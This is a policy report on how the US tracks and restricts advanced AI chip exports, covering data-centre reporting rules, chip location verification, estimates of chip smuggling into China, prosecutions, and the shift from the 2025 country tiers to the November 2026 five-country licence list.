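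Measuring by electricity use gives a different distribution. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of data centres' electricity use in 2024, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent. These figures include every kind of data centre, so they probably understate how concentrated AI computing is. Researchers at Oxford looked instead at where the big cloud companies offer AI hardware and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, the *New York Times* reported in June 2025. Their count covers hardware the public can rent but leaves out private clusters.

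The evidence supports ranking the United States first and China second, by a wide margin, but it does not support a precise order below them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated from sales data that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An error of one percentage point in a country's share is therefore about 150,000 H100s, enough for nearly 200 installations at the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Officials would do better to sort countries into broad bands than to rank them individually, and to repeat the sorting often, because one large new campus can move a small country up several places.

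### What governments have asked companies to report

A government could avoid much of this guesswork by making companies report what they have. The Biden administration proposed two such reporting requirements through BIS in 2024.

In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners. Providers would have had to record names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. These rules would have come close to revealing the end customer, but they covered only American clouds and their resellers, so the Portuguese operator would not have had to report anything.

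The second proposal, in September 2024, concerned developers and owners of large clusters in the United States. They would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and on clusters that had very fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold works out as:

10²⁰ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

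That is 133 times the number needed to cross the November 2026 threshold. BIS designed the proposal to give the government information about the country's most powerful AI systems, and it would have been little help in finding a mid-sized cluster abroad.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reports on training and clusters. BIS had not yet finalised that proposal or the one for identity checks. The identity checks rest on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke that day, so an administration could take them up again without waiting for Congress.

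#### The monthly reports under section 743.10

The November 2026 rule created a narrower reporting duty. Most advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, but BIS exempts those going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the transaction is reported. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report it, not the data centre as such. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that shipped servers on 30 November 2026 had to report them by the next day.

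National Law Review lists what each report must contain. The table adds what BIS can and cannot learn from each field.

| Field | What BIS learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction parties and their ultimate parents | Who supplied the chips, who acquired them and which groups they belong to | Who rents the chips afterwards |
| Ultimate destination | Where the chips are meant to go | Whether they stay there |
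| Any additional end users | Other organisations due to receive and use the hardware | Probably, customers who only connect remotely |
| Classification, down to the paragraph | Which control applies | What the chips are doing |
| Product name and stock-keeping unit (SKU) | The exact model | Which individual units went to the site |
| TPP | How powerful the product is | How heavily anyone uses it |
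| Quantity | With TPP, how much computing power the shipment adds | How much the site already had |
| Transaction date | When the chips changed hands | When they started work, and for whom |

The new fields give the Bureau of Industry and Security much more information than it used to get from routine reports, and let an analyst add up computing power by country and by corporate group each month. For certain other exports, the bureau asks for little beyond the classification and the number of units.

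The list has no field for serial numbers, though. An inspector who finds 1,000 H100s can confirm that the number matches the report, but cannot tell from the report whether they are the same chips. An operator could sell the reported chips and borrow others for the visit.

The reports also don't reliably identify the end customer. The EAR define an end user as someone abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, but a remote customer uses chips without receiving them. If an American cloud company installed 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and rented 800 of them to a Chinese games studio, the supplier's report would show the American owner and 15,832,000 TPP of new capacity. Under the usual definition of end user, the report could omit the studio, even though the studio's share is over the threshold for a licence.

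For other buyers in the five countries, BIS can ask about customers when it considers the licence application. The reports and applications together should now cover most new lawful shipments there. They will not cover earlier arrivals, and shipments already on their way had 30 days to finish under the old rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A new shipment to Portugal usually requires neither a report nor a licence. BIS will therefore soon know considerably more about Thailand than about much of Europe, and officials could easily conclude that Thailand has a bigger problem just because BIS has better records on it.

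#### Records that come closer to the customer

The customer checks that suppliers must now obtain from foreign data centres are the best evidence of who rents the chips, but BIS has to know which supplier to ask and which site to ask about. Operators may not yet have the most important number, the aggregate TPP across all their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that operators will have to devise a way to measure it, which most of them probably had no reason to do before.

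The reports required under the exemption for recommender systems may be an unexpectedly good source. According to WilmerHale, the exporter files them. A company needs the exemption only if Chinese or other restricted customers would otherwise take the data centre over the threshold. BIS can therefore use each filing to identify a site with a lot of restricted demand, and then ask whether the site runs only recommender systems.

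BIS also gets information from chip factories, at the other end of the supply chain. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that a chip designer seeking "authorised" status must agree to give the factory certain information, which the factory then reports to BIS. These reports can expose a front company that orders chips for someone else, but they don't show which data centre the finished chips end up in.

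#### Malaysia and the European Union

Malaysia, as a host country, has its own controls on advanced AI chips. The *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, took effect in July 2025 and requires companies to have permits for trade in American chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. This gives the authorities a record of departures. The directive covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the same figure as in the American rules, along with some less powerful ones. The ministry can take action against anyone who makes a false declaration or evades the permit requirement.

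Malaysia has also announced that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could then check the imports against the power use. A site with 1,000 working H100s should draw roughly 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If it draws 300 kilowatts for months, the chips may be idle or may have been moved elsewhere. If it draws 5 megawatts, it has other equipment or more chips than it declared. Neither disclosure would name the customers, so officials would still have to ask the operator.

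The European Union's energy-efficiency rules already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other technical details every year. The 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw up to about 970 kilowatts, so a site that used H100s to cross the American threshold would normally have to report. The Portuguese site would too, but its report would cover energy, water and equipment capacity and would not identify the chips or the tenants.

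The EU's AI Act can also reveal some users of computing capacity, because it requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations and intend to offer it in Europe. A Chinese company that trained a model in Portugal for use only in China might not have to notify the Commission.

### Checking a chip's location directly

All these records are only reliable if people tell the truth, so engineers have proposed getting the location from the chip itself. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre and is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) therefore favours locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to respond to a message.

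A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Someone trying to cheat can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive early.

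The method is much better at showing that a chip is not in China than at counting the chips in each country. No realistic timing measurement could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. The method is also less effective at ruling out China when the server is in northern Vietnam, because a chip could be close to the server but across the Chinese border. It also depends on the key staying secret, since someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Singapore to answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

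Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location partly from communication delays, starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers would choose whether to install it, so smugglers could easily avoid it, though it would help honest companies keep track of their own equipment.

#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced AI chips have a location-verification mechanism before export. Licensed exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere it should not be, had gone to an unauthorised user or had been tampered with. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study whether to require further security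 features.

Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill lapses on 3 January 2027 if it has not become law by then. In the meantime, BIS could make location checks a condition of individual licences, but this would not cover countries where buyers do not need a licence. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks.

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that chips should have no "kill switches" or "backdoors", because hackers would eventually find them. Supporters answer that a location check needs only a signed reply and gives nobody the power to turn a chip off, which is true of the timing method. But the bill also calls for studies of further features, so Nvidia has some reason to worry about what would follow. Any software that answers outside messages also gives attackers something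 new to probe. Publishing the code and letting customers audit it would help.

Another objection is that tracking could reduce sales of American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American tracking proposals. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer hardware that the U.S. government cannot track. For now, they have few good alternatives to the best American chips, and some may find an automatic check less intrusive than a visit from an inspector. The objection will get stronger as Chinese chips improve.

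The practical difficulties seem more serious than either of these. The bill concerns future exports, so it would do little about chips already abroad. Suppliers could offer an update for chips that have suitable keys, but a smuggler would not install it. A chip's failure to respond would give BIS some reason to ask about it, but chips also stop responding when they are broken, in storage or on a network deliberately cut off from the internet. If BIS monitored a million chips and 2 per cent failed to respond for innocent reasons in a given month, it would have 20,000 false leads, far more than its officers could follow up.

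Location checks would also miss the violation in Portugal. All 4,000 H100s, including the 1,000 that the operator had just rented to the Chinese subsidiary, would respond promptly from the building near Lisbon where they have been since 2025.

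## Judging the risk that chips are diverted through a country

Unlike the Portuguese operator, which could break the rules without moving a chip, smugglers have to get chips across a border, and they usually leave traces on the way. The smugglers' methods determine which authorities could notice those traces.

### Four routes to a restricted user

The crudest method is to falsely declare servers as ordinary parts. Customs officers in the country of departure or transit can catch this by opening the box, or by noticing that its weight or value doesn't fit the goods described. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 falsely declared servers, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). If nobody opens the box, the transit country has little record of the shipment beyond the false declaration.

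Buying through an intermediary requires fewer false statements at the border. A company orders the chips as if for its own use, accepts delivery at the address on the paperwork and then passes them on. Customs may find nothing wrong with the first shipment. The company registry, the tax office and the banks are more likely to notice a problem, because the company may have no staff and its money may come from China. The manufacturer can also ask why a company with one small office needs a thousand servers.

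Some operators install the chips and move them later, so an inspector who visits in the first month finds them all in place. Once the chips are moved, the host country's authorities might notice a fall in electricity use or an outgoing shipment, and a later inspector might discover from the serial numbers that chips are missing.

Remote rental leaves no customs record, so the host government would have to look for evidence in the operator's contracts, customer accounts and usage logs, and in bank records. Companies long treated rental as lawful, so contracts from before November 2026 probably name the real customer more often than later ones will.

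A country with excellent customs officers can have very little chip smuggling but a lot of remote use of its chips by Chinese users. Officials should therefore judge the two risks separately.

### How many chips reach China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

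The researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from manufacturers and reexport some of the chips. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they order, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was probably unreliable.

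Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher estimate. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

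Epoch combined two calculations. One uses indictments and news reports, which contain allegations about some 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The assumed detection rate makes an enormous difference. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

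150,000 ÷ 10% detected = 1,500,000

150,000 ÷ 25% detected = 600,000

150,000 ÷ 80% detected = 187,500

Epoch's estimate of the detection rate ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable in the absence of anything better. Allegations about servers from the Californian manufacturer Super Micro and about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up 89 per cent of the total. A convincing innocent explanation in either case would remove a large part of the evidence.

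The other calculation uses China's grey market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The results are close, but ranges this wide would very likely overlap anyway.

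*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The table shows Epoch's comparison of the estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
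| Total to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The CNAS figure here is lower than its estimate of 140,000 chips because CNAS assumed that many of the chips were older and weaker than the H100. An error in the CNAS work could affect all three estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch's grey-market calculation uses much of the CNAS method.

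Epoch's estimate leaves out remote rental. It also does not break the total down by transit country, so officials choosing between Malaysia and Thailand need other evidence, such as trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling. Smugglers have a strong reason to deceive Malaysian customs but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because China does not enforce American export controls.

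The Super Micro allegations provide a rough price, because Epoch converts $2.5 billion worth of those servers into 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap comes to:

$3.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100-equivalents

That is 27 per cent of Epoch's median for all smuggling. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Import statistics usually record a product's country of origin, while export statistics record the final destination as far as the exporter knows it. If a Malaysian factory sold a server to a Hong Kong trader without knowing that the trader would resell it on the mainland, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong.

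C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a different set of countries in shipment records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS 2026). Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Shipments this small would barely show in national trade totals.

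### The American prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper led to what Nicholas Ganjei, the U.S. Attorney in Houston, called the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The case involved $160 million worth of chips, but Ganjei said investigators had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China.

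The Super Micro case is much larger. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which allegedly posed as the end user and had them sent on to China. The only specific figure the department gives for diverted servers is at least $510 million, which covers a few weeks in April and May 2025.

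One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the Southeast Asian company as Thai, but the Justice Department's announcement does not name the company's country.

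Three more cases involve Southeast Asian routes. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) concerns Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly bought chips and, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports the arrest of Greg Lui, owner of the Californian firm Earthmade Computer.

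| Case | Alleged value or quantity | Places on the route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hong Kong and other destinations not named | Guilty pleas from Hsu and Hao Global (October 2025); charges against two others |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; H100 and H200 shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people (November 2025) |
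| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and an unnamed Southeast Asian country | Guilty plea from Sun (October 2026); co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, with trial set for 2 November 2026; Ruei-Tsang Chang a fugitive |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars' worth of chips sought | Thailand | Charges against three people (March 2026) |
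| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Charges against Lui (October 2026) |

The charges are allegations, and the guilty pleas do not prove the case against anyone else. Separately, a California court sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

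Adding up the table's dollar values by country would be a mistake because some refer to purchases, some to attempts and some to completed exports. The same shipment can also appear under both Taiwan and its next stop.

### Testing the warning signs

BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at customers founded after the October 2022 controls, and at data centres that might lack the infrastructure to run the chips. Officials and researchers also watch for sudden growth in imports, refusals to allow checks, Chinese ownership and the use of free-trade zones.

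**Buyers without facilities** appear repeatedly in the cases. Ganjei described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, and prosecutors call Janford Realtor a front. According to the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. But Hao Global and Janford Realtor were in Texas and Florida, so officials who looked for shell companies only in transit countries would have missed them. Officials relying on this sign would also miss the real cloud companies in the CNAS model, and they could wrongly suspect the many honest start-ups that order chips before their data centres are ready.

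Refusing an inspection is suspicious, but agreeing to one doesn't prove that the chips are still in place. Prosecutors say that conspirators in the Super Micro case put thousands of non-working replica machines in a warehouse for the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later used some of them to deceive Commerce Department inspectors. Besides counting boxes, inspectors need to confirm that the machines work and compare their electronic identities with the manufacturer's records.

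**Chinese ownership** has a mixed record as a warning sign. One of the Gatekeeper defendants ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. But Hsu owned Hao Global himself, and Liaw is an American citizen who co-founded Super Micro. Payments may be a better clue, because banks have records of them even when a company's listed owners raise no concern. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for Hsu's scheme, and prosecutors allege that the Florida group received over $3.89 million from there.

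**A jump in imports** can reveal only large operations. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year, as Tom's Hardware reported. Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, which could account for the increase. Officials can compare the imports with electricity use. In the Earthmade case, 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If all the computers imported that month had been servers of that kind, each drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts:

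$1.87 billion ÷ $281,000 ≈ 6,650 servers

6,650 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 68 megawatts

If new data centres added far less demand than that over the following months, officials would have good reason to ask where the servers were. But the 400 A100s in the Florida case would be too few to notice in the monthly total.

**Free-trade zones** let companies store and repack goods without completing ordinary import procedures, so concern about them is reasonable. The Justice Department's announcements about Gatekeeper, Janford Realtor and Super Micro do not mention one, but diversion through the zones could go unprosecuted because poor records would make cases there harder to build.

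Even a good warning sign produces many false alarms when most buyers are honest. Suppose that 20 of a country's 1,000 buyers divert chips, and that a sign applies to 80 per cent of them and to 10 per cent of the honest ones:

Diverters with the sign: 20 × 80% = 16

Honest buyers with the sign: 980 × 10% = 98

Only 14 per cent of buyers with the sign are diverting chips. If a second, unrelated sign is equally accurate, the share rises to 57 per cent among buyers with both. A combination of signs is therefore much stronger evidence than a single sign, though real signs are seldom unrelated (new companies often lack premises, for instance). The think tank CSIS finds in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because they overlook how the risk compounds when smugglers combine tactics.

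### Countries that look harder find more

A seizure is evidence that smugglers used a country and that its authorities were looking. Suppose that 10,000 chips leak through Country A, which detects 5 per cent of them, and 2,000 leak through Country B, which detects half:

Country A: 10,000 × 5% = 500 chips found

Country B: 2,000 × 50% = 1,000 chips found

Suppose Country B has a fifth as much smuggling as Country A but twice as many recorded cases. If Washington punished Country B for those cases, Country B's officials would have a strong reason to stop looking for smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan indicted nine people over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips. Punishing Taiwan for that indictment, or Malaysia for its seizure, would carry the same risk.

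American prosecutions are also biased toward cases with a link to the United States, because those are the cases in which American investigators can most easily get documents and make arrests. All five cases in the table involve companies in the United States, people living there or servers assembled there. If a Vietnamese company bought servers from a Taiwanese assembler and sent them to Shenzhen, American prosecutors would find it much harder to build a case. This may be one reason why the Vietnamese and Indian routes that C4ADS found do not appear in the table.

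The cases are also old by the time they become public. Prosecutors charged Lui in October 2026 over a conspiracy that began in 2023. Smugglers can change countries long before the public learns from an indictment which one they were using. If BIS sends more officers to the countries where it has found cases, those officers will find more cases there, which will make the original choice look right even if it was wrong.

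BIS could reduce the bias by recording how many checks it makes as well as how many problems it finds. Ten problems in 200 checks suggest a lower rate than five in 20, if officials chose the sites in a similar way. Officials usually choose suspicious sites, so they should also check some at random.

Evidence from inside China would help more, because it does not depend on how hard the transit country looks for smuggling. Suppose investigators obtained the serial numbers of 100 smuggled chips on sale in China, and manufacturers' records showed that 40 had originally gone to buyers in Thailand. That would be a serious reason to look at Thailand, even if its police had never made an arrest. Investigators could also check how many of the 100 were already part of a known case, which would give them a rough detection rate for chips to use instead of one taken from tax evasion. The sample would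 still miss chips that Chinese companies smuggled for their own use and never put on sale.

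## How Washington has sorted countries

BIS could judge each transit country on its own record if it had serial numbers from China's grey market. Washington has had to sort countries with much less information, and has tried two very different methods since the start of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule put every country into one of three tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. The November 2026 rule left most of the world alone and named five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where most buyers now need a licence.

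### The three tiers of January 2025

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries in Group D:5, which stayed under a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel and all five countries that BIS named in 2026.

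A company operating in a top-tier country could buy advanced AI chips without a licence if its headquarters were also in a top-tier country. A Singaporean company's data centre in Tokyo would not have qualified, because Singapore was outside the top tier.

Each middle-tier country had a ceiling of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025, 2026 and 2027 combined:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

An applicant could expect a licence below the ceiling and a refusal above it. The 4,000 H100s near Lisbon would have used 8 per cent of Portugal's ceiling. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could have doubled its country's ceiling to about 100,000 H100s.

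Many buyers could get chips that did not count towards the ceiling. A buyer needed no licence for orders totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies that met security standards could apply for approved status, which came with much larger allowances. An approved company from the middle tier could have built up roughly 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. An approved company from the top tier could have put up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 per cent in all countries outside the top tier combined, though an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's ceiling for ordinary buyers.

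### Why BIS chose tiers, and who objected

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying chips to companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The ceilings would also have kept most of the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries. They would have limited the damage from smuggling too, since a country cannot divert more chips than it receives. This was useful because the evidence on diversion was so poor, and officials would not have needed to know which middle-tier country was diverting chips.

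But it meant restricting many countries that nobody suspected. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and 17 were in the middle. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split would also have been very hard to police. Spain faced no limit and Portugal did, but goods move between them without customs checks, so a company could have driven a truckload of servers across the border uninspected.

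American companies objected to losing sales. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Oracle, which runs data centres around the world, lobbied hard against it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would turn to China for their AI infrastructure. China could not have supplied many of them at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would go to customers in China. Four middle-tier countries buying up to their ceilings would have needed about that many. Smith's warning was more plausible for the end of the decade.

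Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. According to Morrison Foerster, the decision came after protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

BIS promised a replacement but did not describe it. For the next 18 months BIS left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations without enforcing it, and companies could not be sure which parts still reflected the agency's view of the law. In November 2026 BIS removed the tiers, the ceilings and a separate licence requirement for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS kept an exception for companies that need the chips for manufacturing.

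### The licence requirement for five countries

A list of five countries in section 742.6 of the EAR has replaced the tiers. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to one of them now needs a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Thai cloud company needs a licence to sell its old servers to a Thai university.

This is stricter for small buyers than the Diffusion Rule would have been. Under that rule, the university could have ordered 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but now it needs a licence for even a single server. Large buyers may be better off, because no published ceiling limits how many chips BIS can license for Thailand.

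BIS decides applications case by case. National Law Review (2026) lists three things that it will consider:

- the effect on U.S. national security and foreign policy
- how effective the country's own export controls are
- how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement

Two of these criteria concern the buyer's government, so the buyer cannot meet them on its own. A bank in Jakarta with spotless records could wait longer for its servers, or not get them, because Indonesian customs officers do not answer letters from BIS. This gives the bank a reason to complain to its own government, which may be part of the purpose.

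The criteria are also vague. BIS has not said whether it would prefer a government that has an export control law but never uses it, or one that has no suitable law but lets American officials inspect whatever they like. Brazil belongs to the international groups that coordinate controls on missile technology and nuclear supplies, while Indonesia and Thailand belong to neither, but Brazil's membership shows little about whether its officials could trace a server.

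#### American recipients

Recipients with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the supplier files the monthly reports described earlier. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor in the same city has to apply for one and wait. This will especially irritate governments that want "sovereign" computing power, owned by their own companies.

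The difference is sound for enforcement because BIS can subpoena and fine an American parent, but cannot easily do so to an Indonesian telecoms company. Yet Hao Global and Janford Realtor were in Texas and Florida. A shell company with an American address could claim the exemption for a warehouse in Bangkok, and its supplier's monthly report would look much like a report for Microsoft. BIS would have to check the names in those reports for the exemption to be safe.

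The exemption may not last in its present form either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether such restrictions will become policy.

#### Chip designers

Being on the list also affects companies that design chips. A factory used to have several ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip is in the strictest class. According to National Law Review, two of them no longer work if the chip's designer is in one of the five countries or has its ultimate parent there. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status before a factory in Taiwan can treat its chips as less restricted. This may affect a Singaporean start-up designing a chip for cars, even if it has never bought an H100.

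#### Adding more countries

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The five had little warning. BIS released the rule on a Sunday and put it into effect that Thursday, without waiting for comments. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, gave companies 120 days to prepare.

A short list that officials can extend quickly suits smuggling routes that keep changing. But it also leaves BIS reacting late, because a smuggler who can no longer use Thailand can register a company in the Philippines the same week, while officials have to notice the new route before they can add the country. The Diffusion Rule would have covered the Philippines from the start.

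### Licences through the older Country Groups

Some countries are missing from the list because their buyers already needed licences. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries covered by the October 2023 expansion through Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS made the change because it had seen Chinese organisations using third countries to get restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The additions it lists include Vietnam, Egypt and several Gulf states. The November 2026 rule restored this arrangement, with a special provision for the United Arab Emirates.

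The table compares the two methods for an ordinary buyer, with no Chinese owner and no Chinese customers.

| Buyer's country | Tier in January 2025 | Licence needed since November 2026 | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Top | No | None needed |
| Portugal, India | Middle | No | None needed |
| Vietnam | Middle | Yes, through Group D:1 | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Middle | Yes, by name, unless the recipient is U.S.-headquartered | Case by case |
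| China | Bottom | Yes, through Group D:5 | Presumption of denial, except for some weaker chips |

The Vietnamese row is odd because Vietnam has a Cold War designation but gets easier licensing treatment on paper than Singapore, which Washington singled out for diversion in 2026. A&O Shearman reports that applications for D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Vietnam, get a presumption of approval. Yet Vietnam was one of the three countries on the smuggling routes that C4ADS traced, and few people would argue that its export controls are better than Singapore's. BIS may well look harder at Vietnamese applications than the policy implies.

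### The evidence on the five

BIS gave the same reason for the whole group, which was its worry that controlled equipment was going to organisations and countries of concern without authorisation, according to the passage of the rule quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). BIS describes the risk in these countries as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, and half the world's countries would meet the first if "normal" means average.

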